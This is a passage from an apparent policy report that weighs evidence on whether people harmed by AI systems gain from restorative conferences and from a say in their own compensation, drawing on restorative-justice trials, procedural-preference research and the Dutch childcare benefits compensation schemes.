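Some of the London robbery and burglary victims also completed a standard clinical questionnaire on post-traumatic stress symptoms. The conference group had milder symptoms soon after their cases ended and again six months later. Neither difference was quite statistically significant. If conferences had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time, and the usual threshold is 5%. Nobody measured the victims' symptoms before the draw, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

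### What an effect size of 0.30 means

Strang and colleagues express the gap in satisfaction in the UK trials as an effect size, d, of 0.30. This statistic is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around the average. When the answers are only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", researchers can estimate d from the odds of being satisfied. In the conference group, 72 people were satisfied for every 28 who weren't, so the odds were 2.57. In the control group, the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. The ratio of the two odds is 1.71. Its natural logarithm, 0.54, multiplied by √3/π (about 0.55) gives 0.30.

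If satisfaction followed a bell curve, a typical victim in the conference group would be more satisfied than about 62% of the control group, compared with 50% if the conference had no effect. Out of 100 victims whose cases go to a conference, 12 are satisfied because of it, which is a worthwhile gain for them. About 60 would have been satisfied anyway, and 28 are not satisfied either way. These figures assume that the conference leaves nobody dissatisfied who would otherwise have been satisfied.

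The review's summary also gives an effect on satisfaction of 0.327, which looks like an average for all ten trials, but the detailed results list the same number as the effect for Canberra alone. The review treats the sites separately because their questions were hard to compare. It is safer to read the evidence as three results in the same direction than as one pooled estimate.

### Weaknesses in the trials

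The researchers randomly assigned cases or offenders, and each victim was placed in the same group as their case or offender. Police have to record every offender they arrest, but they don't have to list everyone affected by a burglary, so no trial started with a complete list of victims. Strang and colleagues accept that their evidence about victims is only quasi-experimental. Random assignment should still have made the groups broadly similar, but it can't guarantee that the people interviewed in each group were similar.

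Many victims gave no interview. Response rates ranged from 42% of cases in the London control group to 92% in the control group of the Canberra property trial, and Indianapolis reported no rate. The interviews listed by site add up to 706, not 734. The missing interviews matter most in London, where the researchers interviewed victims in 59% of conference cases but 42% of control cases.

In a rough calculation, the 12-point gap vanishes if response rates across the UK matched London's and half of the conference victims who did not respond were satisfied, compared with 65% of the control victims who did not respond. Satisfaction would then be 63% in each group. There is no particular reason to think the non-respondents differed in this way, but the Canberra trials found a similar gap with response rates of 84% or more, so their result is more dependable than the UK one.

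The evidence is also limited because both sides were supposed to agree to meet before being randomly assigned. The review excluded two trials in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where the organizers asked for consent only after assignment. So many people refused that only 49% of offenders in the property trial and 32% in the violence trial received the treatment they were assigned. The ten remaining trials covered people who were willing to meet, so they don't show how a conference would affect an electrician who wants no further contact with the company.

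Even that willingness may be overstated. Strang, Sherman and colleagues (2006) write in *Victim Evaluations of Face-to-Face Restorative Justice Conferences* that the invitation in Canberra "did not seek consent but simply asked victims when it would be convenient". About 90% of victims cooperated. Some may have been keen, but others may have assumed they were expected to come.

The reviewers were reviewing their own work. Lawrence Sherman wrote the grant proposals and initial designs for all ten trials, he and Heather Strang directed the seven UK trials, and they and a third reviewer ran and analyzed the two in Canberra. This is less worrying because the trials they controlled most closely did not produce the best results. A separate team at the University of Sheffield evaluated the UK trials and found a gap of 12 points, close to the 14 points the reviewers found in Canberra. The largest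 gap, 24 points, came from Indianapolis, where another team ran the trial without contact with the reviewers. That figure is the least precise, however, because it is based on interviews with only 92 victims.

The review probably makes conferences look worse than they are, because it counted victims by the group they were assigned to, whether or not their conference took place. Some conferences never happened because the offender didn't cooperate or the facilitator didn't organize them, and victims who had expected a conference and didn't get one were among the most dissatisfied. In Canberra, 70% of the victims who attended a conference were satisfied, compared with 60% of everyone assigned to one.

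The lower figure is the fairer guide to a policy because any real program will have cancellations. Cancellations are also a risk for companies. If the property company promises the electrician a meeting with the people who ran the agent and then sends a form letter, she may end up angrier than if it had promised nothing.

### What other reviews found

Researchers weren't always confident that victims preferred restorative justice. An early literature review, Department of Justice Canada's *Victims' Experiences with, Expectations and Perceptions of Restorative Justice*, reported that most participants were satisfied, but found no clear evidence that they were more satisfied than victims whose cases went through the ordinary system. It found only one study rigorous enough to show cause and effect.

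An early meta-analysis, Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Practices*, was more positive. Across 13 tests of victim satisfaction, it found an average effect of +0.19 (95% confidence interval +0.08 to +0.30). Individual results ranged from -0.19 to +0.44, so at least one program left victims less satisfied than the alternative did.

Later work mostly supports the direction of the Campbell result. Kimbrell, Wilson and Olaghere (2023), in *Restorative justice programs and practices in juvenile justice*, combined 79 evaluations from 57 studies. They found that these programs meaningfully raised victims' sense of satisfaction and fairness, and they considered these results more promising than those on reoffending. But only 18 of the evaluations used random assignment, and in those the apparent drop in reoffending was smaller and not statistically significant.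 Weaker designs may also overstate the victim results, so those should be read with caution.

A second meta-analysis from 2023, by four Canadian researchers, covered 27 studies from four decades. It found greater satisfaction with restorative justice than with the traditional system, but too little high-quality research to draw many other clear conclusions, according to the John Howard Society's *Research shows modest advantages for restorative justice* (2025).

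Newer reviews have done little to improve the evidence on victims. Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people*, aimed to study offending rather than what victims gained. Hudson and Berger (2026), in *Restorative justice processes and intimate partner violence*, still rely on Strang's 2002 book about the Canberra trials and a 2018 review for the claim of higher satisfaction. Scheuerman and Keith (2025), in *Taking stock of the Reintegrative Shaming Experiments (RISE)*, note that various researchers have used the Canberra data to highlight obstacles and unintended consequences. As of 2026, we can be fairly sure that willing victims tend to be more satisfied after a conference, but much less sure by how much.

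### Sharing a decision and making it alone

None of these trials gave victims the final say. Both sides have to agree to a conference plan, so the trials are at most evidence for making the decision jointly.

The trials support joint decisions only indirectly, because they compared having a conference with not having one. A conference usually gives the victim a say in the plan, an explanation, an apology and the support of family or friends, and any of these could have produced the benefit. If most of the benefit came from the apology, the electrician might gain nearly as much from a sincere apology followed by an ombudsman's ruling.

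In Canberra, a conference replaced prosecution, so its plan was the main response to the crime. In the UK, the ordinary process continued alongside the conference, and in some trials a judge still had to pass sentence. If victims valued a share in the decision most, one might expect a much bigger gain in Canberra, but the gains were 14 points in Canberra and 12 in the UK. The two sets of trials differed in many other ways, including the crimes and the questions asked, so this is only weak evidence against crediting most of the benefit to taking part in the decision.

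Letting the victim decide alone could leave her better or worse off than a conference would. She could insist on payment, which few of the Canberra victims received, but an apology she dictated would probably mean less to her. To find out, researchers would need to vary only who sets the amends. They could give every harmed person the same meeting and explanation, then randomly assign the decision to her, to both sides together or to an outsider.

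The trials also compared conferences with a weak alternative. Criminal courts rarely gave victims an apology and weren't designed to ask what they needed. A conference might have little advantage over an ombudsman who consulted the electrician, kept her informed and ordered a public correction. Only the Indianapolis trial had a control group outside the ordinary system. The conference still did much better there, but the alternative programs varied and only some involved the victim.

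### From individual offenders to AI companies

The offenders in the ten trials were individuals, many of them young, whom victims could meet and judge for themselves. In a 2006 article, Strang and colleagues suggested two reasons why such a meeting might help. One comes from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which people talk through a frightening event in a safe place until the memory becomes less distressing. Victims can also ask "why me?", a question that comes up almost every time, and they usually learn that nobody had singled them out. The other comes from the sociologist Randall Collins, who thinks an intense, shared meeting can leave people with more confidence and a sense of common values. No study had compared these theories by the time of the 2013 review.

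The part about information applies fairly well to AI. The electrician can ask why the agent called her a fraud, and an engineer can tell her that it merged two people's records and that nobody had anything against her. She would then know more than she does now, whether she finds the explanation reassuring or is insulted that nobody was paying attention.

It is doubtful that the emotional benefits of these conferences would carry over to AI cases. Observers saw less remorse, fewer tears and shorter discussions in conferences without a personal victim, which the Campbell review left out. In an AI case the harmed person attends, but the company may send someone who had no part in the harm. No trial in the review tested a conference like that. A manager who had personally decided to publish profiles without checking them would be closest to the offenders in the trials.

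Strang and colleagues note that none of the Canberra or UK trials accepted cases with domestic violence or a sexual element. The trials therefore provide very little evidence on how taking part would affect someone whose face an AI system has put into sexual images, for whom meeting the person responsible could be frightening. Kettrey and Reynolds (2024) searched more than 12,000 reports for studies of restorative justice after sexual assault or domestic violence, and found only four that met their standards.

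### Why a satisfied person may still be owed something

The Canberra figures on money show that victims can be more satisfied without receiving more repair. In the court group, 47% of victims wanted money from the offender, and 12% of those received it. In the conference group, 38% wanted money, and 16% of those received it. This means about 6% of all victims in each group both wanted money and got it. Satisfaction was still 14 points higher in the conference group, so money can't explain the difference.

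Strang and colleagues observe that victims didn't always regard money as the most important thing, and 11% of the conference group accepted work or some other benefit instead. That is a fair defense of conferences, since many offenders had little to give. But most of the people who wanted money didn't get it. The review doesn't show their satisfaction separately, and they may have made up much of the 40% of the conference group who didn't report being satisfied.

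A company has no such excuse. If the electrician has lost $1,200 in canceled jobs and the property company sends a thoughtful manager to apologize, she may sincerely tell a researcher that she is satisfied with how the company handled her case, even though she has not recovered the money.

People can also feel safer than they are. In the Canberra property trial, 31% of victims in the conference group expected the offender to commit the same crime against someone else, compared with 54% in the court group. Yet this was the only one of the ten trials in which offenders assigned to conferences went on to have more convictions than those sent to court, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. People harmed by AI could easily be falsely reassured too, because someone like the electrician can judge whether an engineer seems honest but not whether the agent still confuses people who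 share a name.

Satisfaction also depends heavily on what people expected. Department of Justice Canada found that victims were satisfied when events met or exceeded their expectations and tended to be dissatisfied when events fell short. An electrician who expects to be ignored may be delighted with $500. If she then learns that another electrician received $3,700 for the same kind of profile, she will find the $500 insulting. A company could therefore raise its satisfaction scores by keeping expectations low, which is a reason not to let it use those scores as proof that it has paid enough.

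People may also be satisfied with the process but unhappy with the result. Department of Justice Canada describes a study of conferences for young offenders in which 43% of the victims who attended were dissatisfied with the outcome, compared with 23% of those who did not attend. Victims were not randomly assigned to attend, so those who came may have been more dissatisfied because they had been hurt more or had hoped for more. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that people who help shape a plan will like it.

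High satisfaction scores also need a comparison. In *Victims satisfied with restorative justice*, the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's survey of people who took part in 2024, 82% of victims were satisfied with the conference they attended. But in Indianapolis 68% of victims were satisfied without a conference, so much of a figure like 82% may not be due to the conference.

Anyone testing a process for redressing AI harm should ask harmed people what they want before it starts, then record what they are offered and what they receive. The electrician might want a public correction, letters to two clients and $1,200. A researcher could check each item a year later, when copies of the profile may have resurfaced, and ask her whether she is satisfied. If she says she is but has received only half of what she wanted, the company still owes her the rest unless she has knowingly given it up.

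## Whether harmed people want the final say

The electrician might not want to decide her own case. If the property company told her to name any figure, she would have to put a price on her reputation and might wonder for months whether she had asked for too much or too little. Most research on how much control people want in a dispute builds on 1970s work by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker.

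### Control over the process and control over the decision

Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes two kinds of control that Thibaut and Walker distinguished. Decision control is how far the people in a dispute can dictate its outcome by themselves. Process control is control over the information used to decide the dispute, in both the investigation and the hearing. The electrician would have process control if she could demand the agent's logs, choose which clients to call as witnesses and describe the damage in her own way. She would have decision control if the company had to do whatever she said.

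People can control the evidence in a dispute without controlling the decision. In an American or English trial, the two sides gather and present the evidence, and the court decides. Thibaut and Walker thought this was the right arrangement for legal disputes, because one side's gain is usually the other's loss and the two will never agree on the correct answer. They expected people who had presented their own case to find the outcome fairer. For purely scientific questions, they preferred an investigator who controlled both the evidence and the decision.

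Sevier tested these ideas in three experiments and found that people thought deciding liability was mainly about truth, while deciding punishment was mainly about a just allocation. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal whose procedure suited the purpose of the dispute. The electrician might therefore be happy to let an expert establish how the agent merged two people's records, but want to argue in person about what the company owes her.

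Researchers don't always mean the same thing by decision control. Some mean a veto, which a person may want even if they don't want to dictate the outcome.

### When people hand a dispute to somebody else

According to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book, the pair's early experiments found that people wanted a third party to have more control when time was short, when a standard for resolving the dispute existed, and when the two sides were competing. The electrician's claim for money meets at least two of these conditions, since she loses work every week because of the profile and every dollar she receives comes from the company. A correction costs the company little, so she may see less reason to let an outsider decide its wording.

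Diamond and Zeisel were skeptical of these results. The experiments prohibited compromise, which is how most lawsuits end, and people who can't compromise need a judge more. They also doubted that college students could stand in for the public.

The preference for having an outsider decide also varied between countries. In *Procedure* (1976), LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, gave the facts of an assault case to 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg, and offered the winning side five dollars or the equivalent. Half of the students rated 12 ways of settling the case. Those in Chapel Hill liked an adversarial trial best and bargaining least, while those in Hamburg liked mediation best and disliked procedures in which a third party decided. Students in both places wanted a full opportunity to present evidence.

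The researchers speculated that Germany's experience before 1945 had made young people there distrust authority, or that the Hamburg students felt they had enough in common to settle disputes themselves. Even without a firm explanation, the results are a reason not to assume that everyone is glad to hand over the decision.

Real litigants are divided too. Shestowsky (2014), in *The Psychology of Procedural Preference*, surveyed people in California, Oregon and Utah soon after their civil cases were filed. They preferred three procedures to all the others: mediation, a trial before a judge, and negotiation between lawyers with the clients present. A judge imposes a decision, whereas mediation and negotiation settle a case only if both sides agree.

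*How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* reports that 413 litigants in the same three states generally preferred third-party control. They liked having a lawyer speak for them and least liked speaking freely with the other side, which is much of what happens in a restorative conference. They also wanted third-party control over the process more than over the outcome, which fits poorly with the view that people will happily give up the decision as long as they control the process.

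Some of these litigants may have wanted a judge because they expected to win. In Shestowsky's survey, 57% thought they had at least a 90% chance of winning at trial, and the more confident they were, the more they liked having a judge or jury decide. Shestowsky also cites research by Tyler and colleagues in which people chose a procedure for the result they hoped to get, but judged it afterwards by how well they had been treated. The electrician may therefore want more control on the day she finds the profile than she remembers wanting a year later.

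### What victims in Montreal wanted

In *Victims' Perspectives on Restorative Justice* (2004), Jo-Anne Wemmers and Katie Cyr report on 56 crime victims from a mediation program in Montreal, in which victims and offenders try to agree on repair with a mediator's help. Most wanted input but were content to leave the decision to the authorities. They recognized that sentences could become arbitrary if victims decided them, and they wanted their views heard without the burden of deciding.

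*What Fairness Means to Crime Victims* (Wemmers and Cyr, 2006) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same project, this time with 59 interviews. The program dealt with young offenders who had committed minor to moderately serious crimes, and about half of the victims interviewed had suffered assault, robbery or threats. Of an initial 225 victims, the researchers couldn't reach 115 and excluded four, and another 47 refused to take part. Of the 59 interviewed, 39 had met the offender, seven had communicated through the mediator, and 13 had declined mediation.

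The 56 victims may include some of those 13, which could affect the result because people who don't want to meet the offender may also be keener to let somebody else decide. In a conference paper with the same title as the 2004 article, Wemmers and Cyr (2003) studied victims who were "invited" to mediation, whereas the 2004 article refers to victims who participated.

The interviewers asked the 59 victims whether the process was fair, whether they were satisfied with the procedure, how much say they had, and how the staff treated them. The table shows how many judged the process fair, broken down by their other answers.

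| Question | Judged it fair among those who said yes | Judged it fair among those who said no |
|---|---|---|
| Were you sufficiently able to make yourself heard? | 34 of 35 | 4 of 19 |
| Did you have faith in the mediator? | 35 of 36 | 0 of 7 |
| Were you able to make demands? | 32 of 41 | 3 of 3 |
| Did you feel hindered in making demands? | 2 of 10 | 33 of 34 |

Wemmers and Cyr conclude that victims find mediation fair because it offers them recognition and respect, not because it lets them make demands. The role of recognition and respect is well supported, although someone who was unhappy with the whole experience might have answered every question negatively. The evidence that making demands doesn't explain fairness is weak. Only three people said they couldn't make demands, too few to show what happens when victims lack that power, and most of those who felt hindered in making demands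 thought the process unfair.

Everyone who went through mediation could also reject the offender's offer. If the two sides didn't agree, the young person received another sanction, such as community service. The interviews can't show whether these people would have been as content without a veto. They were also willing to let the authorities decide what should happen to an offender, which is a different decision from the electrician's, and nobody asked them to let an official declare that they had accepted the amends.

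### What victims asked for in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's youth conferences gave victims a direct part in writing the plan. After the scheme began in December 2003, researchers observed 185 conferences and interviewed 125 people who had attended as victims. Many of them were representatives, such as volunteers from shop management groups, who spoke about the effects of crime in general. In *The Vengeful Victim?* (2006), Doak and O'Mahony therefore based their analysis of victims' attitudes on interviews with 60 people who had suffered the crime themselves.

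One study examined whether victims with a say would use it for revenge. It found that 95% of the victims helped to devise the plan, and very few tried to dominate the discussion. When interviewers asked why they had come, 87% said they wanted to help the young person and 59% said they wanted to hear an apology. One woman had lost the money for her family's Christmas presents when a boy stole her purse. She asked him to stay out of trouble and donate to a cancer charity, because her mother had died of cancer.

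The plans were mostly mild. About 83% included help for the offender, such as mentoring or treatment for addiction, and 76% included repair for the victim. Only 27% included anything meant as punishment, such as community service or limits on where the offender could go. These figures are a rough guide to what victims chose, because they include plans from conferences that a representative attended in the victim's place. The interviews are better evidence of what victims wanted. When the researchers asked what was missing from the plan, 83% of the victims said nothing was, and only three wanted more punishment, one of whom wanted custody. Just 13% would rather have had a court deal with the case.

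The victims didn't have the final say here either. The young person had to consent to the plan, which then went to the prosecutor or the court as a recommendation. Victims knew that an extreme demand would probably fail, and this may have kept some from making one. They had also chosen to attend, so angrier victims may have stayed at home, although one who came said that guilt had "forced" him to attend.

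### Whether they would decide fairly

The Montreal and Northern Ireland results are fairly consistent. Most victims want to take part, and many are happy for a public body to make the final decision. Doak and O'Mahony cite a study of youth justice in England and Wales in which 72% of the victims who took part did so partly to have a say in resolving the problem. There is little sign that victims want to dictate the outcome alone. A plan that the two sides write together and a court then checks would suit most of them.

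Coscas Williams (2024) argues in *Engaging victims as active citizens in restorative justice* that victims should have a larger role, ideally by taking part in decisions, and that too much protection can turn them into objects of other people's concern. But even this proposal emphasizes control over the process more than the final decision. Wemmers (2020) warns in *Restorative justice*, much as Johnstone did, that programs may use victims to reform offenders, which is a reason to take Coscas Williams's argument seriously.

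It is harder to say whether victims would decide fairly. Doak and O'Mahony make a good case that most victims aren't vengeful, but much of the restraint they saw came from sympathy for a child. The scheme at first dealt with offenders aged 10 to 16, and people wanted to give them a second chance. People are unlikely to feel that way about a property company. Like these victims, the electrician may well want to stop the same thing happening to someone else, and she could reasonably ask for the agent to check identities.

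A person who doesn't want revenge can still get the amount wrong. Shestowsky describes an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues in which people read the same information about a lawsuit while playing one side or the other. Each side thought a judge was more likely to rule in its favor. The electrician could sincerely overestimate her losses in the same way. She could also ask for too little, as the woman with the stolen purse arguably did, and a company that quickly agreed would be taking advantage of her generosity.

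Even a few unreasonable people would matter in a large scheme. Three of the 60 victims in Northern Ireland, or one in 20, wanted more punishment. If one in 20 of the 3,000 tradespeople whom the agent might have confused with others made an excessive demand, the company would face 150 such demands. That is a good reason to let someone review the demands, but not to deny the other 2,850 tradespeople a say.

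### When the alternative is the company

All these victims could leave the decision to a court, a prosecutor or another public authority. If the electrician doesn't decide herself and can't afford to sue, the company that called her a fraud will decide. Someone who trusts a judge to set a fair sum may want to set it herself if the wrongdoer would otherwise do it.

Some evidence suggests that trust matters in this way. The more favorably Shestowsky's litigants rated the court where their case was filed, the more they liked having a judge decide it. In the study by Wemmers and Cyr, none of the seven people who lacked faith in the mediator thought the process was fair. A company would therefore be wrong to argue that harmed people don't want to decide, so it may as well decide for them. The Montreal victims were willing to trust the authorities, but nobody asked whether they would have trusted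 the offender.

People who distrust one decision-maker don't necessarily want to make the decision themselves. The litigants Shestowsky studied liked the idea of a judge deciding less if they thought poorly of the court, but they didn't like mediation, or negotiations they could attend, significantly more. Litigants facing a company liked binding arbitration more than those facing an individual did, perhaps only because they thought arbitration was more likely to happen. These results fit a wish for a better outside decision-maker more than a wish to decide alone. The evidence is indirect, however, because all of these litigants already had a court to go to.

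None of the studies described here surveyed people whom an AI system had harmed. Shambaugh's requests show what one man wanted done, but not who he thought should decide whether it was enough. A useful survey of harmed people would have separate questions about the remedy and the final say, and would state the alternative in each question. The electrician might prefer an ombudsman's decision to her own, but her own to the company's, so she could truthfully answer yes or no if asked only whether she wanted the final say.

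In the Dutch benefits scandal, the government wrongly accused parents of fraud, so they had good reason to distrust it. These parents later gained much more control over their own cases.

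## What happened when victims' own accounts set the compensation in the Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance, using parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and corrects the amount later. For years it could demand back a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill. Families owed thousands of euros, sometimes tens of thousands, and officials treated many of them as fraudsters.

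### What the algorithm did and what officials did

From 2013, the administration used a statistical model to score benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no explanation of the scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory.

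The model affected which parents officials looked at, but officials themselves stopped benefits and set the size of debts, under rules so strict that a small mistake could cost a family the entire benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this strict approach until 2019. Many parents got into trouble without the model, because antifraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their clients. Officials also wrongly labeled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in installments.

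A better model would therefore have prevented only some of the harm. The compensation schemes don't depend on whether the model selected a parent, so they are better evidence about repairing harm done by a powerful organization than about repairing harm done by an algorithm in particular.

### What recognized parents receive first

Parents who apply for compensation first get a quick check. Those who pass receive €30,000, and the state cancels their debts to public bodies and pays off their arrears on private debts. A fuller assessment, which includes a conversation with the parent, then establishes what the tax administration did wrong and in which years. In February 2026, state secretary Sandra Palmen told parliament that the responsible agency had assessed all 69,000-plus applications and that recognized parents had received €40,400 on average (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris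 van Financiën*, 2026).

A month later, Palmen answered written questions from the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). By the end of 2025, the agency had recognized 43,753 parents. The quick check had rejected 14,805 parents whom the fuller assessment later recognized, equal to about a third of that total. This is a strong argument for hearing people before rejecting them.

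These steps settle what happened and who is responsible. Some parents also lost a job, a home or a marriage, and they can claim extra compensation. The schemes for this extra compensation differ in how they decide what the state owes.

### Evidence of actual loss, or the parent's story

In the older route, an independent commission on actual damage, the Commissie Werkelijke Schade (CWS), advises the agency. A parent must make it plausible that she lost a particular amount and that her benefit problems caused the loss, but she doesn't have to prove this as strictly as in court or produce every receipt. CWS also receives an extensive file from the government, which can contradict her account.

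In October 2023, the foundation Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH) began testing another method, which it developed with affected parents. SGH works under a contract with the finance ministry. It starts from the parent's own story, asks for few documents and applies standard compensation amounts.

The figures below come from the Dutch Ministry of Finance's own review of the trial, *Evaluatie van de pilot (Gelijk)waardig Herstel* (2024). The payments are averages and exclude what parents had already received for the same losses.

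| | CWS | SGH |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the amount | Parent's account, government records and supporting documents | Parent's account, with documents for five kinds of loss |
| Decisions or settlements by April 2024 | About 500 | 91 |
| Average time | About 60 weeks | About 21 weeks |
| Average extra payment | €18,000 | €128,000 |
| Running cost per parent | €36,000 | €2,760 to €4,350 |
| If the parent disagrees | She can object, then appeal | She can refuse to sign |

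The ministry had expected the opposite. In 2023 it forecast average payments of €35,000 at CWS and only €10,000 to €15,000 in settlements, because it thought the worst-affected parents would choose CWS.

### From a story to a signed settlement

SGH first matches the parent with a volunteer, called a listening writer, who has taken a one-hour online course. The parent can ask for someone else if they don't get on. The parent and volunteer meet where and when the parent likes, and the volunteer writes down everything that happened to the family. This takes about seven weeks on average. SGH wants ordinary citizens to do the writing because it regards the scandal as a failure of Dutch society as a whole, and the volunteer represents that society finally listening.

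If the parent then chooses to have the losses calculated, an analyst, usually a lawyer hired through a firm such as KPMG, reads the statement and asks the parent about gaps and contradictions. The analyst works through 28 kinds of loss in five areas: work, housing, finances, family and health. A parent who missed out on a career, for example, receives a fixed €20,000. Compensation for lost income depends on how many hours of work the parent lost, for up to seven years, and the parent has to supply an employment record. A second analyst checks the calculation.

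Standard amounts let SGH avoid arguing over what caused each loss. Suppose a loss is worth €10,000, and the benefits scandal caused it in about seven of every ten families that report it. Paying all ten families €7,000 costs the state as much in compensation as paying the seven in full, and it saves the cost of investigating each case. Three families get money for a loss with another cause, and seven get less than they should. SGH's advisers say the framework allows for uncertainty in this way, but the ministry's evaluators couldn't find out how the discount was calculated. Without that calculation, nobody can tell whether the standard amounts are too high or too low.

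The analyst explains the result, including the items that don't apply, to the parent, who accepts or refuses it. If the parent accepts, SGH sends the ministry the calculation, the supporting documents and usually an explanatory note, but never the story. The ministry has about a week and a half for its checks, and then both sides sign, often at a ceremony. The parent gives up any further claim, and the ministry pays within four weeks.

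The parent therefore has a strong voice and a veto, which is close to what most victims wanted in the research on who should have the final say. She doesn't set the amount, and the ministry had little control over it because it had agreed to sign every settlement during the trial.

### Why nearly everyone signed

The Dutch Ministry of Finance reported that 95% of the first participants signed a settlement. In all 91 settlements the parent received more money, ranging from €20,294 to €236,356 and averaging €128,084. The eight parents interviewed by the evaluators were satisfied, and several said they finally felt treated as a person rather than a number. One had left the scheme because it didn't cover business losses or future losses, but was still content with how SGH had treated them.

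SGH had put forward all eight. None had also gone through CWS, so they couldn't compare the two from experience, and the parents who chose SGH may have suffered different losses from those who chose CWS. The evaluators, about ten finance ministry officials working for four weeks, asked readers not to use their figures to compare the schemes. That warning applies above all to the gap between €18,000 and €128,000. The difference in time is probably more reliable, since CWS had a long queue, but even SGH took 21 weeks, far longer than the eight weeks it had planned. Some parents needed breaks because telling their story was so hard on them.

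The money also makes it difficult to know why parents signed. A parent offered €128,000 may sign regardless of what she thinks of the process. To learn how much being believed mattered, researchers would have to offer similar parents the same sums through both schemes.

Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel's *Leermonitor* (2026), a monthly progress report, counts 2,880 signed settlements by July 31, 2026. Another 55 parents had declined to sign and 275 had left the scheme. The acceptance rate was therefore 98% among parents who either signed or declined, or about 90% if those who left are included. Palmen's answers in the Tweede Kamer give an average payment of just over €76,000 for more than 1,700 settlements since the summer of 2024, about 40% less than in the trial. Nearly everyone still signed, so the unusually large early payments can't fully explain the high acceptance rate. But parents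 may also have signed because €76,000 is still a lot of money and they had no quick alternative.

### When the story and the documents disagreed

The evaluators examined 14 of the newest settlement files, which they expected to be better than a random sample because SGH had been improving its work. In 11 of the 14, the documents contradicted the calculation or lacked the information needed to check it, and SGH had not explained the problem in the file.

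In one case, SGH compensated a parent for losing a full-time income from 2018, although the employment record showed that the parent had worked substantial hours in 2018 and 2019. In another, the tax administration sent a letter cutting a parent's benefit to zero and withdrew it the next day. The next reduction came five years later and was lawful, because the child had turned 12. SGH still compensated this parent for being out of work from the year of the one-day mistake.

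The evaluators also compared dates in 47 files. In 17 of them, SGH had paid for losses that predated the first harmful decision identified in the government's assessment. SGH explained three of these cases, one of which may have been just a mistyped year.

SGH replied that the parents' statements explained many of the discrepancies and that the official record was sometimes wrong. For instance, one employment record didn't show full-time work, but SGH found the parent's account of it credible. The evaluators accepted that they couldn't call any payment unjustified, because they hadn't asked to see the statements. That is fair to SGH, but without the statements, nobody outside the foundation could tell a justified exception from a mistake.

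Parents in similar positions might also have received different amounts. Some who had given up plans to study received the €20,000 for a missed career and others didn't, for no reason that the evaluators could see in the files. The tax administration had demanded a little over €1,100 from one parent, who was due about €83,000 in compensation. Another had faced a demand for €57,800 and was due €76,000. Both awards may be justified, because a small debt can cost one family its home while another family pays off a large one. SGH calls this the domino effect. But nobody can check such an explanation unless it is in the file.

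When the ministry checked 88 settlements, it found incomplete documents in 34. It had no agreed rule for handling missing or conflicting documents, and it signed and paid every settlement without reducing any. Some officials were uneasy about signing papers they couldn't explain.

### Why proof hurts, and why the ministry wants it

Many of these parents had spent years trying to prove to the tax administration that they weren't fraudsters. When the finance ministry, which is responsible for that administration, asks them for payslips, it can feel like the same accusation again. Parents told the evaluators that having to supply such papers could reopen the trauma. The evaluators therefore avoided the word "proof" and wrote "supporting documents" wherever they could.

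The Dutch Ministry of Finance calls the result a dilemma. Parents recover better if nobody asks them for evidence or checks their stories against official files. But the ministry is spending public money, so it has to justify each payment to auditors and taxpayers. It also has to be able to explain to a parent who got €18,000 through CWS why someone else got €128,000. An agreement signed by both sides doesn't provide that justification, because they can agree on a sum that the law doesn't support.

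The evaluators proposed having a third party check whether SGH was following its agreed rules. SGH had already appointed a committee of specialists in personal injury law, but it reviewed only the standard amounts, not how analysts applied them. The third party would preferably check each calculation before the parent saw it. If the check came later, a parent who had already heard a figure of €120,000 would take a cut to €90,000 as a sign that the government didn't believe her.

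Another way to reduce the burden is to collect records without asking the parent for them. The government's newer online scheme is meant to do this by supplying documents that public bodies already hold. This works for a change of address or an employment history, but not for a broken relationship. A parent who distrusts the state may also not want it gathering more files about her.

### From a trial to the main scheme

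In January 2025, the government-appointed Van Dam committee advised the cabinet to simplify the system to two routes to extra compensation, both using one generous set of standard amounts. The government agreed and took the amounts from SGH, as Ergin and Palmen (2025) record in *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, an exchange between a member of parliament and the state secretary. In December 2025, the government opened SGH to all parents with extra losses and launched MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), an online route that the ministry runs itself.

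In MijnHerstel, parents enter the events that caused them losses, preferably with help from a lawyer or someone they trust. They show that some events are plausible by explaining them, and others by providing documents. Palmen described this process in a second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), dated March 17, and insisted that no "proof" was necessary. A parent who has to find a dismissal letter from 2011 might see no difference between showing that an event is plausible and proving it.

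The standard routes do not cover "all parents". They presume that wrongful repayment demands caused the losses that followed, so they exclude parents whose only complaint is that officials wrongly refused them a payment plan. Parents who had repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years no longer get the presumption automatically. Under the rules announced in March 2026, they get it if officials stopped their benefit while they were still using childcare, if at least 12 months passed without the benefit being even partly restored, or if they were living at or below the subsistence level. Otherwise they have to explain why a small repayment did so much damage. This seems a sensible response to the €1,100 case, because parents have to explain more only when their account is surprising.

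The standard amounts don't fit every parent, since a parent may have lost a company or an income far above the norm. Since July 1, 2026, parents can turn down a standard offer they have received and ask for an individual calculation. They then have to show that the problems with their benefits plausibly caused their losses, and the ministry expects many of them to end up with less. They can't go back to the standard offer after switching. If the parent and the government can't agree, the government issues a formal decision.

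Because the scheme is built around one parent's account, it can miss losses suffered by the people around her, even when her whole account is believed. Palmen wrote in March that compensation for debts run up by children should come through their parents' payment for lost income. According to *Blijf op de hoogte*, the news page of Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH), the foundation's standard amounts don't take young people's debts into account.

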